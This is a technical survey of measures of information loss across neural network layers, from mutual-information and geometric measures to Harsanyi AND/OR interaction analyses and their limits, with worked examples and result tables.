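If the inputs are continuous, I(X; T) is generally infinite, because a number with unlimited decimal places can carry unlimited information. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), this holds for the standard activation functions, including ReLU.

The binned estimates vary during training, but they measure clustering. They fall when representations crowd into fewer bins. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins small enough, the curves for the original network flattened out at 12 bits.

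### Noisy and binary networks

Making the network itself noisy is one way to give mutual information a finite and changing value. Goldfeld and colleagues added a small random number to the output of every hidden unit during both training and measurement. Moderate noise did little harm to accuracy. A classifier of handwritten digits made about 50 errors on its validation images without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

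They illustrated the effect with one noisy tanh unit and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 belongs to the other. If the four are equally likely and the noise is small, the information can be worked out from which outputs are still distinguishable:

| Outputs that the noise leaves distinguishable | Information about the input |
|---|---|
| All four | 2 bits |
| Three, after two inputs of the same class merge | 1.5 bits |
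| Two, one for each class | 0.81 bits |

The last figure is also the entropy of the label. During training, the measured information rose as the four outputs moved apart, then fell as they merged within each class. This kind of compression is real, and it consists of examples from the same class becoming hard to tell apart.

Compression still did not explain generalisation. In a noisy version of the original tanh network, two layers kept compressing while the test loss got worse. A variant that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which prevents tight clusters, showed almost no compression. Its test loss did not worsen, and its accuracy was slightly higher (98% against 97%).

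*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) found compression in networks whose activation functions do not saturate, so Saxe and colleagues' explanation is not the only one. But the amount of compression varied a lot with the random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *Information Bottleneck*, which computed information exactly in networks with rounded numbers instead of estimating it, found no compression in hidden ReLU layers.

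Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) ran the most careful recent test, in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*. They trained 375 networks in which the hidden units under study could output only 0 or 1, which makes mutual information finite without bins or added noise. In a large majority of experiments, the layer compressed its input, and its information about the input ended at least 25% below the peak. In one network for handwritten digits, this information ended just above 3.3 bits, the entropy of ten equally likely digits, which suggests that the layer had collapsed to about one pattern per digit. Networks with compressed representations did not consistently generalise better, and the relationship depended on the task, network design and regularisation.

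Nothnagel and Geiger also show that little of this scales to wide layers. A layer of D binary units has 2^D possible patterns. When there are far more patterns than test examples, nearly every example produces a different pattern, and the estimate stays close to the logarithm of the number of examples. With 10,000 images, the estimate is about 13.3 bits for any wide layer, whatever it has learned. They put the limit for reliable estimates at about ten units, while layers in current language models have thousands.

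The 2017 claim has therefore failed as a general account of deep learning, though the idea has been revived in other forms. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the bottleneck in terms of synergy, the extra predictive power inputs have when combined, and finds compression phases with five activation functions. Because it replaces the disputed quantity with a different one, its results do not support the original measurements.

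*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the theory to the training of OLMo2 language models. The models with 7 and 32 billion parameters first gained information about their outputs and then lost information about their inputs, as the 2017 theory predicts, but the model with 1 billion parameters behaved quite differently. Since Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely keep different vectors, the models are very unlikely to have lost exact information. More likely, the vectors for similar contexts moved closer together, as in the tanh networks. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that residual connections also tend to work against compression.

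Compression can still be useful. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves that limiting the information in hidden layers is one way to control generalisation error, though not a necessary one.

### How far an input can change

Mutual information describes a layer's behaviour over a whole set of inputs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, instead took one image at a time and measured how much noise each pixel can take before the layer's representation changes. Each pixel i gets independent random noise with its own standard deviation σ_i. An optimiser then looks for the noisiest image that the layer still represents in nearly the same way:

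- maximise the sum over pixels of H_i = log σ_i + ½ log(2πe)
- while keeping the average of ‖h(x + noise) − h(x)‖² equal to ε

Here h(x) is the layer's representation of image x, and H_i is the entropy of the noise on pixel i. Ma and colleagues call the sum strict information discarding. A high value means that later layers would receive nearly the same input for many different images.

Suppose an image has two pixels and a layer outputs (x1, 0.1·x2). The average squared change in the output is then σ1² + 0.01·σ2². For a given average change, the sum of the entropies is greatest when the two terms are equal, so the second pixel gets ten times as much noise as the first and its entropy is higher by log 10, or 3.3 bits.

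Some layers produce larger numbers than others, so ε must be scaled to each layer for a fair comparison. Ma and colleagues set it to 1.5 times the change that small, uniform noise on the image causes at that layer. As a check, they divided one layer's weights by four and multiplied the next layer's by four, which leaves the network's output unchanged. This hardly affected their measure, but it did change measures based on gradients.

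This choice gives the same score to a layer that copies every pixel and a layer that outputs only the sum of all pixels, because both respond equally to every pixel, even though nobody could recover the image from the sum. The measure mostly captures how unevenly a layer depends on different pixels.

Ma and colleagues use the sum of pixels as an example to explain why they need a second measure, reconstruction uncertainty. To compute it, they train a decoder to rebuild the image from the representation, then apply the same entropy formula to the errors in the rebuilt pixels. The two measures can disagree in the other direction too, since a decoder can often fill in an ignored pixel from its neighbours.

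Deep networks usually discarded more information than shallow ones on both measures. Inserting a narrow block without a skip connection into a residual network sharply increased discarding at that point. Strict discarding was similar in networks trained to reproduce their input and networks trained to classify it, which is odd if the measure tracks what a task requires.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measures how much of a layer's own input a linear decoder can rebuild from the layer's output. It uses small patches of the input to each convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same filters at every position in an image) and scores the decoder by R², the share of the patches' variance that it recovers.

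In seven of nine image classifiers, the decoder recovered nearly all of the variance at the first layer but only 10% to 40% at the last, counting only layers with filters wider than one pixel. A layer loses more when its input varies in many directions and its output has few channels to hold them, which explains the losses better than depth does. In ResNet-50, layers that expand the number of channels scored close to 1 at every depth.

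Relative to random weights, training raised recoverability in some networks and lowered it in others. Much of what a layer discards may therefore depend on its shape rather than on what it has learned. A residual network can also keep information that a low-scoring layer discards, because the skip connection carries the block's input past the layer.

### Knowledge points

Pixel-level discarding also led to an attempt to count what a layer knows. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid and computed the entropy H_i of the tolerated noise in each cell. They counted a cell if

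average H over the background − H_i > b

where b was usually 0.2. They called these cells visual concepts. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification*, an extended version of the work, renamed them knowledge points. Points on the object count as relevant to the task, and points on the background as mostly irrelevant.

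Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate the representations of a teacher network. On a dataset of bird photographs, the first fully connected layer of a VGG-16 student averaged 43.8 points on the bird and 8.7 on the background. The same layer of a VGG-16 trained without a teacher averaged 22.5 and 11.3. In the corresponding layer of ResNet-152, however, the student had slightly fewer points on the bird than the network without a teacher (44.8 against 45.6). They also found that networks with a larger share of points on the bird tended to classify more accurately.

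The threshold for a knowledge point is low. With natural logarithms, a threshold of 0.2 means that a cell counts once it tolerates about 18% less noise than a typical background cell. Each layer is also measured against its own background average, so if a layer discarded more information everywhere by the same amount, its count would stay the same. In the VGG-16 without a teacher, the count on the bird was 22.5, 23.3 and 23.3 in three successive layers, but we can't tell from these counts whether the layers preserved the same amount of information about the image.

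A knowledge point is a place in an image, so it doesn't identify which concept the layer uses there. A cell over a bird's wing may count as a knowledge point because the layer uses the wing's colour, outline or texture.

### Counting directions

Because mutual information is hard to estimate, many researchers study the geometry of representations instead. They run many inputs through a network and treat the representations at one layer as a cloud of points. The cloud's numerical rank is the number of directions in which it varies appreciably. To find it, researchers divide the total variance among perpendicular directions, starting with the direction of greatest variance, and count the directions whose variance exceeds a cutoff.

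Suppose that a layer has five units and that the variances along its five directions are 80, 15, 4, 0.9 and 0.1.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Variance above zero (exact rank) | 5 |
| Variance above 1% of the largest, i.e. above 0.8 | 4 |
| Directions needed to reach 98% of the total variance | 3 |
| Matrix-based entropy, as an equivalent number of equal directions | 1.9 |

Spiridonov and colleagues used the 98% rule to count the directions in each layer's input. In image classifiers, the numerical rank often falls in the later layers, which affects how well their representations transfer to different data.

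Matrix-based entropy avoids a cutoff. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, put the vectors into the rows of a matrix Z and compute the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, which measure the strength of each direction. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p_i, and in its most common form the entropy is

S = −Σ p_i log p_i

For the spectrum above (assuming the cloud is centred on zero), the shares are 0.8, 0.15, 0.04, 0.009 and 0.001, and the entropy is 0.92 bits. Two equally strong directions would give 1 bit, so this layer has the equivalent of 1.9 such directions. Despite its name, this quantity is not the Shannon entropy of the representations. Multiplying the weakest direction by 100 would change it a lot without adding any information.

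Skean and colleagues mostly apply the formula to the tokens of a single prompt. An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), found that this prompt entropy dips in the middle layers of the transformer Pythia and that the dip deepens during training. The dip was much weaker in Mamba, a language model with a different design. Repeating one token throughout a prompt lowered the entropy, and replacing tokens with random ones raised it, so a high value can simply mean that the text is disordered. The formula also does not subtract the average vector, so a large component shared by all tokens will lower the entropy even if the differences between tokens stay intact.

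### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it. If the cloud is curved, its intrinsic dimension can be lower than its rank. A coiled thread, for example, extends in three directions, so its rank is 3, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number is enough to say where on the thread a point lies.

The usual estimators compare distances between neighbours. In a space of d dimensions, the number of points within distance r of a given point grows roughly as r^d. The more dimensions there are, the more similar the distances to the nearest few neighbours become. Zhang and colleagues, who tested language models on abstract word patterns, use the formula

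d = 1 / (average of log(r_k / r_j))

where r_j is the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour, k is 20, and the average runs over all points and all j below k. With only the two nearest neighbours, the average logarithm is 1 in one dimension and 0.05 in twenty. In twenty dimensions the second neighbour is therefore typically only about 5% farther away than the first.

Language models use a very small part of the space available to them. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak intrinsic dimension of about 19 to 22 in six models whose vectors have between 768 and 2,048 numbers. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives a range of 5 to 38 for models whose vectors have up to 4,096 numbers.

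The dimension often rises in the early layers and then falls. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found a peak in the middle layers of every model it tested on ordinary text, and a second peak near the end in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. According to *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), earlier studies took such peaks to mark the point where abstract information about syntax and meaning appears. The shared depth suggests a connection, but knowing that a layer has a dimension of 20 doesn't tell us what the 20 coordinates represent. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* found that a lower dimension in the last layer went with higher accuracy in Llama models, but called dimension a weak proxy for performance.

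Pythia's middle layers thus appear to compress representations by one measure and expand them by another. The two results are compatible because prompt entropy compares tokens within one text, while the intrinsic dimension here compares the last tokens of thousands of different texts. The tokens within a prompt may share one strong direction even as the differences between prompts vary along more dimensions.

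### Why a total cannot name the lost concept

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Mutual information with the input | How many inputs can an ideal observer still tell apart? |
| Mutual information with the label | How well could an ideal observer predict this label? |
| Strict information discarding | Which pixels can change without changing the representation? |
| Reconstruction uncertainty | How precisely can a decoder rebuild the image? |
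| Knowledge points | How many regions matter more than the background? |
| Numerical rank | In how many directions do the representations vary appreciably? |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many coordinates locate a point within the cloud? |
| Matrix-based entropy | How evenly is the variation spread over directions? |

Mutual information with the label is the only measure that refers to a concept, and the researcher chooses that concept. Pixel-based measures can identify a region but not the property that a layer extracts from it. Geometric measures use only the cloud of points and ignore which input produced each point.

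These measures can stay the same even when the features that can be read linearly change. Suppose one layer outputs two independent, fair random bits, (x1, x2), and the next outputs (x1 XOR x2, x2). Both layers hold two bits of information about the input. Their outputs form the same set of four equally likely points, so the numerical rank, intrinsic dimension and matrix-based entropy are unchanged. But a linear readout can now recover x1 XOR x2 and can no longer recover x1.

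## Breaking an output into interactions between parts of the input

Interactions are the patterns of input parts that Cheng and colleagues count as knowledge. Unlike entropy, rank and dimension, they can show which parts of an input a network combines. Most of the theory of interactions, including Cheng and colleagues' work, comes from Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

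### Masking and AND interactions

The method first divides an input into n parts, such as patches of an image or words of a sentence. A researcher masks some of the parts by replacing each with a neutral baseline value, and records the network's score v. The baseline may be the average colour for a patch or a special mask token for a word. The score is usually log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Each part can be visible or masked, so an input has 2^n versions and 2^n scores.

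Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, applied a measure from game theory to these scores. The Harsanyi dividend measures what a group of players achieves jointly, beyond what its smaller subgroups achieve. For a set S of input parts it is

I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(x_T)

Here T runs over every subset of S, including the empty set and S itself, |S| is the number of parts in S, and x_T is the input with only the parts in T visible. Suppose that an input has two parts, an eye and a nose:

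| Visible parts | Score | Effect of this set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Eye | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Nose | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Eye and nose | 3 | 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2 |

The nose alone has no effect, but it adds 2 to the output when the eye is visible. This is an AND interaction, because masking either part removes the effect. The order of an interaction is the number of parts in it, so this one has order 2. Researchers use order as a measure of complexity and have linked it to generalisation.

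The Shapley value, a popular measure of how much each part contributes, divides every interaction's effect equally among its members. In the example, the eye gets 1 + 1 = 2 and the nose gets 1. These values add up to the full score of 3, but they don't show that the nose matters only when the eye is present.

### OR interactions and the learned split

Now suppose that the score is 1 whenever the eye, the nose or both are visible. The AND effects are 1 for the eye, 1 for the nose and −1 for the pair, which is a clumsy description of a simple rule. An OR interaction describes it with one number:

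I_or(S) = −Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(x_{N∖T})

N is the set of all parts, so x_{N∖T} is the input with only the parts in T masked. The formula gives −(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = 1 for the pair and 0 for each single part. The number of AND interactions that one OR interaction can replace grows quickly with the number of parts. A network that recognises sky when any of ten patches is blue has one OR interaction, but describing it with AND interactions alone would take 1,023 of them.

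A network's score may contain both AND and OR interactions, and the outputs alone do not determine how much belongs to each. Cheng and colleagues split each score v(x_T) into 0.5·v(x_T) + γ_T for the AND interactions and 0.5·v(x_T) − γ_T for the OR interactions. An optimiser then chooses the values of γ_T that minimise the total size of all the effects. It may also subtract part of each score as noise, up to 4% of the difference between the scores of the fully visible and fully masked inputs.

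### The matching theorem

The AND effects exactly reproduce the network's score on every masked version of the input. If I(∅) stands for the score with everything masked, then for any set S of visible parts

v(x_S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of I(T)

We can prove this by replacing each I(T) on the right with its definition. The score v(x_L) of a smaller set L then appears once for every set T that contains L and lies within S. If S has k parts that L lacks, there are 2^k such sets. Half of them give v(x_L) a plus sign and half a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only v(x_S) is left. A similar argument covers AND and OR interactions together.

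The proof only rewrites 2^n scores as 2^n effects, so it works for any table of 2^n numbers, including random ones. The theorem alone is therefore not evidence about how neural networks work.

Ren, Li and colleagues overlooked this in an early test of the method, which compared how well several explanation methods reproduce a network's scores on masked inputs. For a five-layer network trained on census data, the average squared error was 55.6 with Shapley values and less than a hundred-billionth with Harsanyi dividends. But the theorem guarantees that Harsanyi dividends have no error apart from rounding, and n Shapley values cannot generally reproduce 2^n scores.

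Their tests on functions with known interactions are more informative. One such function is y = x1x3 + x3x4x5 + x4x6, where every x is 0 or 1 and each product is an AND. The method recovered all the interactions in these functions, and nearly all the interactions from networks trained to imitate similar functions. This is good evidence that the method can find AND and OR rules when a network has learned them, but not that ordinary networks work by such rules.

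Li and Zhang (2023), who are members of the group, raise the same doubt in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* They acknowledge that the effects might be only a mathematical transformation and might not represent anything meaningful that the network learned.

### Counting salient interactions

The main empirical evidence is sparsity, meaning that only a few of the 2^n effects are large. Researchers usually call an interaction salient if its effect exceeds 5% of the largest effect. By this rule, Li and Zhang found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input in networks for images, tables and three-dimensional shapes.

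Cheng and colleagues counted these interactions in two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) counted them in three language models, using 1,000 sentences.

| Network or data | Parts per input | Average salient interactions |
|---|---|---|
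| Image classifiers, MNIST | 10 patches | 21.8 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-10 | 12 patches | 45.6 |
| OPT-1.3B | 10 words | 28.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 10 words | 50.5 |
| Aquila-7B | 10 words | 30.1 |

These counts are small compared with the number of possible subsets, which is 1,024 for ten parts and 4,096 for twelve. They also vary a lot between inputs. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation was 52, which is larger than the average.

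The networks' scores are clearly more orderly than random numbers. An effect of order k is calculated by adding and subtracting 2^k scores, so if the scores were independent random numbers, its typical size would be 2^(k/2) times that of a single score, or 32 times for order 10. Several hundred of the 1,024 effects would then exceed the 5% cutoff.

### Why sparsity might be expected

Ren, Gao and colleagues prove that interactions are sparse under three conditions:

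1. There are no interactions above some order M, which is less than n.
2. On average, the score does not fall as more parts become visible.
3. The average score does not collapse when parts are masked. With m′ visible parts it is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m visible parts, where m′ is at most m and p is a positive constant.

The third condition limits how much a network's score can depend on having all parts of the input present at once. If p is 1, showing half of the parts must preserve at least half of the average score, measured relative to the score for the fully masked input. In the three language models, p was around 0.9 to 1.5.

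Under these conditions, the number of salient interactions of order k grows at most like n^(p+δ) / (τ·|η|). Here τ is the cutoff for salience, δ is a correction that the theorem also bounds, and η is the sum of all the order-k effects divided by the sum of their absolute values. If positive and negative effects nearly cancel, η is close to zero and the bound becomes weak. In the language models, the bound averaged between 184 and 293 interactions out of 1,024, several times the measured counts.

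In this comparison, Ren, Gao and colleagues set M to 9 for inputs of ten words, so the first condition excluded only one interaction, the one that contains all ten. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences. The remaining sentences had more salient interactions, between 43 and 80 on average, but these were still sparse. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for sparsity, and the theorem does not explain all the sparsity observed in the experiments.

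Ren, Gao and colleagues also list cases where interactions are not sparse, such as judging whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, which extends XOR to more bits. With ten bits that are all on, and zero as the baseline, every set of k bits has an effect of (−2)^(k−1), and 386 sets exceed the 5% cutoff. A network that solved this task perfectly would have learned a short, exact rule, but the method would break it into hundreds of interactions.

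They conclude that sparsity comes from the task rather than the network's design, because it appears when a task requires smooth behaviour on partly hidden inputs. This seems right, but it weakens the link between sparsity and concepts. For a ten-word input, a model that only added up one number per word would have at most ten interactions, all of order 1, without combining any words.

For this reason, Li and Zhang expect interactions to be not only sparse but also to recur across inputs of the same class and across networks trained for the same task, and to push consistently towards a particular class. In a classifier of three-dimensional shapes, the light, front wheel and middle frame of a motorbike jointly raised the score in all five examples they show.

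Agreement between networks can be weaker. Ren, Li and colleagues trained pairs of five-layer networks with the same design but different starting weights, then compared the sizes of their interaction effects. The similarity was between 0.25 and 0.38 on three datasets, where 1 means identical. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed inputs, raised it to between 0.47 and 0.63.

### The choice of baseline

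Every effect depends on the value that replaces a masked part of the input. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* with the function f = w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3) at x_p = 3 and x_q = 4. Setting x_p to 2 or x_q to 3 makes the function zero, so they treat 2 and 3 as the correct baselines.

| Set | Effect with baselines 2 and 3 | Effect with baselines 1 and 1 |
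|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 0 | 2w |
| x_p | 0 | −4w |
| x_q | 0 | −3w |
| x_p and x_q | w | 6w |

The function and the input are the same in both columns, but one interaction in one column becomes four in the other. More generally, m wrong baselines can split one interaction of this kind into as many as 2^m. Both columns satisfy the matching theorem, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

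Real images have no obviously correct baseline. Black or grey patches can create edges that were not in the picture, and blurring leaves coarse shapes intact. Ren, Zhou and colleagues masked random parts of 20 images from each of two datasets. After subtracting the interaction strength found in white noise, they measured the strength in the masked images as a fraction of the strength in the originals.

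| Baseline | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values predicted from the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Masked images can contain interactions even with a perfect baseline, because their visible parts still interact. But on MNIST, with a baseline of zero, the masked images had stronger interactions than the originals, which suggests that masking created some of them.

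Ren, Zhou and colleagues address this problem by learning the baselines. By Occam's razor, the best baselines are in principle those that leave the fewest salient interactions. Searching for them directly would take too much computation, so the researchers instead penalise low-order effects, because wrong baselines tend to split one complex interaction into many simple ones. On artificial functions with known baselines of 0 or 1, at least 98% of the learned values were closer to the correct value than to the other. On functions from an earlier study, 87% to 92% were.

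Learned baselines seem better at removing information, but they make sparsity harder to interpret. If researchers choose the baselines that give the fewest interactions, that choice is partly why they find so few. The penalty on low-order effects could also skew a comparison between simple and complex interactions. Cheng and colleagues describe learned baselines as a way to remove bias, but used average values in their own image experiments.

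Masked inputs are also unlike anything in ordinary training data. If an input has ten parts, 62% of its masked versions hide at least five of them. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that masked regions can influence a network's errors more than visible ones do. Some interactions may therefore describe how a network reacts to damaged images rather than how it recognises intact ones. A learned baseline may reduce this problem, but a picture with most of its patches missing will still look unnatural.

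### How the fit and the cutoff affect the counts

The split between AND and OR interactions also favours sparsity. With ten parts there are 1,024 scores to explain, and the optimiser can adjust 1,024 values of γ to make the effects small. This fitting would make random scores look sparser too, so a fair comparison would set Cheng and colleagues' counts against counts from random scores fitted in the same way, rather than from the raw random scores described earlier.

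The noise allowance adds more freedom. An interaction of order 10 combines 1,024 scores. In a plain AND decomposition, changing each score by 4% of the overall score difference could change the interaction's effect by up to 41 times that difference. For a pair of parts, the effect could change by at most 16% of the difference. The allowance is useful because small errors in the scores can otherwise produce large false interactions. Cheng and colleagues found almost the same interactions with allowances of 3%, 4% and 5%.

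The cutoff for salience is also a choice. For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 counts, Cheng and colleagues set it at 5% of the largest effect in any of the images, so an image with generally weak effects will have few salient interactions. A relative cutoff also does not limit the combined size of the effects it excludes. A hundred effects at 4% of the largest one would not count as salient, but together they could add up to four times its size. A better test is whether the salient interactions alone can predict the scores. Ren, Li and colleagues report that 10 to 100 of them were usually enough for a good approximation.

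### The cost of long inputs

Calculating these interactions exactly takes 2^n runs of the network for an input with n parts. Ten parts take 1,024 runs, and twenty take about a million. A hundred would take about 10^30, which is too many to run.

This explains why the experiments use so few parts. Cheng and colleagues divided each CIFAR-10 image into 64 patches, but calculated interactions among only 12, chosen at random from the central region. Their counts come from 100 MNIST images and 30 CIFAR-10 images. Studying layers multiplies the computation, because each layer needs its own set of scores. Ren, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method is far from computationally efficient.

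Methods that handle longer inputs cannot list every interaction, so they search for the large ones. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, reached about 1,000 parts in this way. They are a separate group, based in California, and their method uses Fourier coefficients instead of Harsanyi dividends:

v(x_S) = Σ over T of (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T)

The coefficient F(T) has a plus sign if an even number of the parts in T are visible, and a minus sign if the number is odd. SPEX chooses masks that divide the coefficients into groups, and the scores give only the sum of each group. If a group contains just one large coefficient, SPEX uses further masks, designed with an error-correcting code, to identify the parts in that coefficient's T. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX finds the interaction between "never" and "fails", whereas methods that score words separately treat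 both as positive.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX by using it to predict a model's scores on random masks. Unlike the matching theorem, this test can fail. SPEX predicted the scores up to 20% better than methods that consider parts one at a time. On questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, the interactions it found also agreed with the sentences human annotators had marked as necessary.

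SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input with 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this number roughly tenfold. They train a set of decision trees to imitate the model's scores on masked inputs, then calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of trees, even for film reviews of 256 to 512 words.

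The saving relies on a pattern that Butler and colleagues found in sentiment analysis and image captioning, where large interactions usually come with large interactions among their subsets. For the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the subsets with one part fewer also had coefficients among the largest. When they masked a language model's attention heads instead of its input, interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers.

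These results are the best independent support for sparsity, but a function that needs few Fourier coefficients may not need few AND interactions, and vice versa. Testing whether ten bits contain an odd number of ones takes 1,023 AND interactions but only one Fourier coefficient and a constant, while a single AND of ten parts takes 1,024 Fourier coefficients.

The difference is limited for interactions among few parts, because a Fourier coefficient for a group of parts contributes only to the AND effects of that group and its subsets. For example, 200 coefficients with at most five parts each would produce no more than 6,400 AND effects, a tiny fraction of those possible in a long text. So if a model's scores depend mostly on small groups of words, as Kang and colleagues found, its AND interactions should be sparse too.

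Kang and colleagues also criticise the AND description itself because it amplifies noise. They report that this made an earlier algorithm for finding sparse AND interactions fail in practice, and they chose Fourier coefficients to avoid it. Ren, Gao and colleagues calculate that the noise in an interaction of order k has 2^k times the variance of the noise in a single score, so the most complex interactions are the hardest to measure reliably. SPEX reduces this problem, but it still depends on masking, so it cannot show whether a model combines words in the same way when the text is intact.

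## Tracking which interactions each layer adds and drops

Calculating interactions requires one score for each masked version of an input. A network's output provides this score, but an intermediate layer outputs hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of which is a score for a class such as "dog". To get a single score, Cheng and colleagues trained a probe on each layer in 2024 and used the probe's confidence as the layer's score.

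### From a layer to a score

The procedure for one layer has four steps:

1. Keep the network fixed and train a linear classifier on the layer's representations to do the network's own task.
2. Divide an input into n parts and make all 2^n masked versions. Run each one through the network as far as this layer, then through the classifier.
3. For each version, record the log-odds that the classifier gives to the true label: v = log(p / (1 − p)) − δ.
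4. Split these scores into AND and OR interactions, as for a network's final output.

Here δ is the same small noise allowance as before, and the optimiser chooses it together with the split into AND and OR parts.

The final layer needs no probe, because the network's own output gives a score. Cheng and colleagues call the interactions in that score the target interactions.

Researchers can compare layers by their interactions because each interaction is defined by a set of input parts, such as the patches that show a dog's eye and nose, and the set is the same at every layer. They can check whether a layer's score depends on the same combinations of parts as the network's answer. Comparing layers unit by unit is meaningless because the seventh unit of one layer has no particular connection with the seventh unit of the next.

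In the plain XOR network, the best linear predictor on the input gives both answers a probability of 50% whatever the bits are, so its log-odds are always zero and it has no interactions. A linear classifier on the hidden layer can reproduce the output, h1 − 2h2, up to a constant factor. With both bits on and a baseline of zero, the effects of x1, x2 and the pair on the score for "exactly one bit is on" are then in the ratio 1 : 1 : −2, as they are at the output. By this measure, the hidden layer adds every interaction in the answer.

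### Overlap, forgotten strength and new strength

The next step is to compare each layer with the final one. For every set of input parts, Cheng and colleagues work out how much of the effect the two layers share. If the two effects have opposite signs, they share nothing. Otherwise the shared effect is the smaller of the two. The remaining quantities follow from this:

- total strength = the sum of the sizes of a layer's salient effects
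- overlap = the sum of the sizes of the shared effects
- forgotten strength = the layer's total strength − overlap
- new strength = the final layer's total strength − overlap
- completeness = overlap / the final layer's total strength
- redundancy = forgotten strength / the layer's total strength

They calculate all of these separately for each order, and separately for AND and OR interactions. (The published formulas balance exactly only if effects below the cutoff for salience count as zero.)

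Suppose that a layer and the final layer have these effects on four sets of parts:

| Set | Layer | Final layer | Overlap | Forgotten | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The overlap of 1.5 is half of the final layer's total strength, so the layer's completeness is 50%. The forgotten strength of 2.0 is 57% of the layer's own total, so its redundancy is 57%.

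An interaction can count as "forgotten" or "new" without vanishing or appearing. Set A's interaction survives but is weaker at the end, so it contributes 0.5 to the forgotten strength. Set C's interaction changes sign, so it counts as both forgotten and new. Only the interactions of B and D vanish or appear.

The results also depend on the scale of the effects. If the layer's classifier were twice as confident, all its effects would double. Completeness would still be 50%, but redundancy would rise from 57% to 79%. Cheng and colleagues therefore divide every effect by the average size of the difference between the layer's scores for fully visible and fully masked inputs. The effects in the table are already scaled this way.

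Dividing a layer's effects by its gap can inflate the layer's strength. For a single input, the gap is the sum of all the effects, so positive and negative ones cancel. If a layer has effects of 3 and −2, the gap is only 1 but the total strength is 5, so layers with more cancellation come out stronger. The gap may also be small because a probe on an early layer barely distinguishes a visible image from a masked one. Dividing by that small gap enlarges all the layer's effects, including those that are mostly noise. Some of the strength a layer seems to have beyond that of the final layer may therefore come from cancelling effects or a weak probe.

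### Results network by network

Cheng and colleagues tracked interactions from layer to layer in five networks. MLP-7 has seven fully connected layers with 1,024 units each, VGG-11 is a plain convolutional network, and ResNet-20 is a residual network, which has skip connections. They trained all three on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on SST-2 to label sentences as positive or negative.

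The interactions came from 100 MNIST images, 30 CIFAR-10 images and 50 SST-2 sentences. Each MNIST image had ten parts, each a patch of 3 × 3 pixels on the digit, and each CIFAR-10 image had twelve patches of 4 × 4 pixels. Each sentence had ten words, and each word counted as one part. Cheng and colleagues also trained MLP-7 on two tabular datasets, one from a census and one commercial.

In every case, simple interactions were stronger than complex ones. Probes on early layers had fewer high-order interactions than probes on later layers, and had less in common with the final layer. Cheng and colleagues say that most networks have a learning phase, in which early and middle layers acquire the target interactions along with many redundant ones, and a forgetting phase, in which later layers remove the redundant ones.

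Their account of the individual networks, which appears in an appendix, is less uniform:

| Network and data | Target interactions | Redundant interactions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Appear in early and middle layers | Late layers drop them, mainly those of high order |
| DistilBERT and BERT on SST-2 | Appear in middle layers | Build up in middle layers, and late layers drop them |
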